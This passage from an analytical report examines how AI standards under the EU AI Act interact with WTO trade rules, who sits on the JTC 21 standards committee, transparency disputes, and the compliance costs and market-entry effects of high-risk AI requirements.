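- Under Article 2.4, a country must use relevant international standards as a basis for its regulations, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for its objective.
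- Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues one of the objectives named in the agreement and accords with relevant international standards benefits from a rebuttable presumption that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

The last two rules make ISO and IEC documents valuable to exporters, and a country that leads work on them can influence what others must use as a basis. In 2002 Peru won a case against a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species. An international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU had not based its regulation on that standard, and that Peru had shown the standard to be effective and appropriate.

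A similar case about AI would be harder to win. Suppose a country requires imported medical scanners with AI to pass a robustness test on images from its own hospitals, with a maximum drop of five points. If an exporter's government cited the ISO/IEC 24029 series, the importing country could reply that it had used the series as a basis and added only the limit that the series leaves open. The EU could likewise defend departing from ISO/IEC 42001 by arguing that a standard built around an organisation's objectives is inappropriate for protecting the public. The complaint about the scanner test would be stronger if domestic scanners were exempt, or if the country rejected equally good evidence from foreign laboratories without a reason.

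A measure described as voluntary can still fall under the stricter WTO rules for technical regulations. In 2012 the Appellate Body treated the American conditions for "dolphin-safe" tuna as a technical regulation. Companies could sell tuna without the label, but could not make any claim about dolphin safety unless they met those conditions. Another government might argue that GB/T 45654 is compulsory in the same sense if officials refuse filings that depart from it. EU harmonised standards are less likely to be challenged this way, since providers may prove compliance by other means.

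But the agreement covers products, not services, and the Chinese standard is written for generative AI services. A chatbot on a foreign website would more likely fall under the WTO's services agreement, whose rules on technical standards are weaker and depend partly on which sectors a country has agreed to open. The Chinese standard also requires models that run on a user's own device to include a security module that checks their output. A foreign phone maker that had to add this module to its handsets would have a better claim that the rule concerns a product.

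Even a government with a good case may not get a final ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing country could appeal to a body that could not hear the case. China and the EU have joined a substitute arbitration arrangement for appeals between its members, but the United States has not. Most disagreements about technical rules never become formal cases. Governments raise them instead in the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade. Countries must give notice of any draft regulation that departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade, and must allow time for comments.

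## Who writes the standards and who bears the cost

Trade rules deal with standards that favour one country's companies over another's, but a standard can also favour some companies within a market, especially if they helped to write it or can easily afford to follow it. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership list of their AI committee, JTC 21, so outsiders have had to estimate who its members work for.

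### The members of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report from a group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, made the best-known count. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who claimed to be on the committee. They added others whom colleagues' posts or conference pages described as members, and found 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
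| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the sample, but the committee is larger. The Commission spoke of more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives more than 300. If there were 300, companies and consultancies could make up anywhere from 26 to 78 per cent of the committee, depending on who the 157 members outside the sample were. The sample may include too many consultants, because they have a commercial reason to advertise their membership online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports it.

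The committee's Inclusiveness Task Group, which ETUC leads, began a survey of members in March 2025. The European Commission, replying to a later inquiry, said the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The full results are on a members-only platform. ETUC described the survey in its newsletter but gave no figures.

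The two counts may be compatible. If the 24 consultants called themselves independent, only 38 per cent of the people in the table would count as industry. Which description is fairer depends on who pays the consultants, and they do not have to disclose their clients.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Two of the 89 members of the British AI committee came from civil society. An officer on another national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work and at most five did the writing.

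EU law gives a seat but no vote to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year in EU grants, which must cover their work on standards of every kind.

Large companies have not always got their way. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the Act. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, but JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. The working group's convenor came from Small Business Standards (SBS), and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing from the beginning. It is unclear whether corporate influence explains the lack of pass marks. The committee's chair said that many participants prefer best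 practice to enforceable requirements, but the committee also lacked agreed tests to base pass marks on.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, so that the public could see the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents of meetings.

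The European Commission (2025) had already said that it could not share member lists and minutes widely because of data protection and copyright, but that anyone interested could join a national body and ask to take part. In February 2026 it added that it did not hold the experts' affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission also objected that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that make AI systems, and the committee would lose their technical knowledge.

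This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against disclosing them, because a public list of employers and clients would not exclude anyone.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But Anjinho also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, and the European Ombudsman's announcement of 27 November was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so the membership list can stay private.

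### Private bodies and questions of fundamental rights

Even a balanced committee might be the wrong body to decide some questions. In a 2021 analysis of the draft Act, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that its requirements were so broad that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. They pointed out that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, and that the European Parliament cannot veto their standards. Unlike the amount of lead a toy releases, the number of additional creditworthy applicants a loan model may refuse in one ethnic group compared with another cannot be determined by measurement.

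In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC similarly argues that EU laws should be substantive enough to leave standards bodies little to interpret, and it opposes letting those bodies define fundamental rights.

The Commission answers that the law sets the aims and officials check the result. Seven of them are registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the draft standards for the Act against a checklist. Under the checklist, a standard should, among other things, leave no room for arbitrary choices and have reproducible tests. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together. ETUC reports that the Commission later asked for a series of improvements to the cybersecurity draft, which the drafters then rewrote. After a standard has been cited in the Official Journal, Parliament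 or a member state can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

The review is more than a formality, but the Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. Where the Act asks for "appropriate" accuracy or an "acceptable" risk, officials have no specified level to compare the standard with.

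The drafts decide less about fundamental rights than the critics feared, because they leave many of these choices to providers. This hardly answers the objection, since a provider can decide alone what error rate is acceptable for loan applicants, while a committee that included consumer and trade union experts would at least have had to argue about it. Legislators could set acceptable levels themselves for a few uses, such as credit and recruitment, but they too would lack agreed tests.

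### Free access to standards

Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling standards, so companies and citizens have often had to pay to read rules with legal effects. In 2018 the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

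On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to disclose the standards. The court had already held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. It now reasoned that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The ruling gives people a right to request these standards from the Commission, but it did not abolish copyright in them or order the standards bodies to put them online.

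The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards, but only once the Official Journal has cited them, because they have no legal effect before then. On this view, the ruling covers EN 18286 but none of the other drafts. The right to read a standard therefore begins when it is too late to change that edition, although the public enquiry partly makes up for this. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the Court took no position on minutes and participant lists.

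Someone would also have to pay for free access. If standards bodies made up for lost sales by raising membership fees, small firms could read the rules more easily but would find it harder to help write them. KAN (2025), a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, wants both participation and documents to be free, which would probably require public money.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that would repeal the 2012 regulation governing the system (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission also says it will widen participation for smaller firms, but those firms' own organisations are less sure. In a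 press text in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited warns that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) calls for stronger representation.

### Estimates of the cost per system

Nobody has yet measured what the high-risk requirements cost, because they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The main estimates date from 2021 and concern the Commission's original proposal. Andrea Renda and colleagues, in a study for the Commission, considered an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated the staff time needed for each requirement:

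| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17 per cent of the development cost for a company that was doing none of this work before. The Commission assumed that companies already did much of it, and estimated the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for the provider, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complied.

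The same study estimated that a new quality management system would cost much more, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft, warned in 2021 that a small company could face costs of up to €400,000, roughly the highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance. Renda's group replied that many companies already had such a system and would only need to adapt it.

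All these figures are uncertain because there were no standards to base them on. The estimate for robustness could be far too low if the final standard requires providers to collect new data from several hospitals, or roughly right if it lets them choose a simple test on data they already have.

### Why small firms pay more

The cost of a quality management system is largely fixed, whatever a company's sales. On the highest estimates, the system would cost €687,000 over five years, or about €137,000 a year. That is about 7 per cent of revenue for a company with annual sales of €2 million, but 0.07 per cent for one with sales of €200 million.

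Testing is also a fixed cost, because the sample size required doesn't depend on how many customers a provider has. By the rule of three, a provider of the emergency triage program from the earlier sections must test it on 3,000 patients without a serious mistake to rule out a rate above one in 1,000. If experts charge €20 to check each case, the test costs €60,000. A company with 600 hospitals as customers can recover this by charging each of them €100, while a newcomer with ten customers would have to charge each €6,000.

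The Act softens these effects by letting providers scale their quality management to the size of their organisation. Notified bodies must also consider small firms' needs when they set fees, but neither measure reduces the cost of the statistical test.

A single European method can also save money. If each of the 27 member states required its own €60,000 test, testing a product for sale throughout the EU would cost €1.62 million. One European test would cost much less, even at twice the price of a national one. Small exporters would gain most, since they can least afford to repeat a fixed cost 27 times. A company that sells only in Portugal would gain nothing and might pay more. The savings may also be smaller for deep learning than for toys, because a hospital may still need to test a model on its own patients.

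The EU usually assumes these benefits. In the preamble to the 2012 regulation, the European Union (2012) states that standards "normally increase competition" and lower costs. Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, reports that the proposed replacement should save €300 million a year, but that figure is a forecast covering standards in every industry.

### Delays and entry in medical devices

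Medical devices offer better evidence, because regulators have controlled access to that market for decades. Since May 2021, stricter EU rules have required more clinical evidence and closer checks by notified bodies. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly because it feared shortages. The backlog delays safe devices as well as unsafe ones. Similar delays could affect AI in medical devices and some biometric systems, but most Annex III providers will assess their own systems.

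In a 2017 study of high-risk devices in the United States, the economist Ariel Stern found that the first company in a new product category waited 34 per cent (about seven months) longer for approval than later entrants. Technical novelty explained little of the delay, but approval became faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines. Small firms were also less likely to be first in a new category. These findings support the case for standards, provided they are specific. If a standard requires a provider to choose and justify its own test, the provider has to guess what an assessor will accept, as the first companies in Stern's study did.

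### Unsafe products and new competitors

Some entry conditions save lives. Since 1974 the United States has required child-resistant packaging for most prescription medicines taken by mouth. The original test closely matched the danger. A panel of 200 young children tried to open the package, and the package passed only if at least 80 per cent of them failed even after a demonstration. Gregory Rodgers estimated in 1996 that the requirement had reduced deaths of children under five from these medicines by about 45 per cent.

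Stricter approval may also keep out unsafe medical devices. In 2016 Thomas Hwang and colleagues compared devices that had reached the EU market first with devices that had reached the American market first. The EU generally required less clinical evidence when these devices were approved. Safety alerts or recalls followed for 27 per cent of the devices that reached the EU first and 14 per cent of those that reached America first. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

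The evidence for AI is thinner. In 2025 Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices that American regulators had authorised. Sixty had been involved in recalls, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. This suggests that requiring validation would stop some faulty products, but the study does not show how many safe ones the requirement would delay.

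Most AI Act standards will prescribe processes, so management-system standards are a closer comparison than packaging tests. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing safety at work. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate, but certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20 per cent. This is encouraging for EN 18286, although an employer notices an injured worker more easily than a bank notices an applicant its model wrongly refused.

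Evidence also suggests that requirements for entering a market protect established companies. Parker Rogers studied what happened when American regulators relaxed the approval rules for particular types of medical device. More firms entered, small and inexperienced firms innovated more, and the prices of procedures using the devices fell. Deaths and serious injuries from faulty devices did not measurably increase. The regulators had presumably chosen devices whose risks they understood well, so the result does not extend to new kinds of AI.

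Data protection law had a comparable effect without any approval procedure. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. The number of suppliers they used had recovered by the end of the year.

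These results suggest that the content of a standard matters more than whether companies must meet one to enter the market. A test that detects dangerous products can justify its cost even if some small firms leave the market. But a standard that requires expensive records and lets providers choose lenient limits may exclude a careful newcomer that can't afford the records, while a careless large company passes. To find out which of these cases describes the AI Act, researchers would need to record how many companies sell high-risk systems and how often those systems cause harm, both before and after December 2027.
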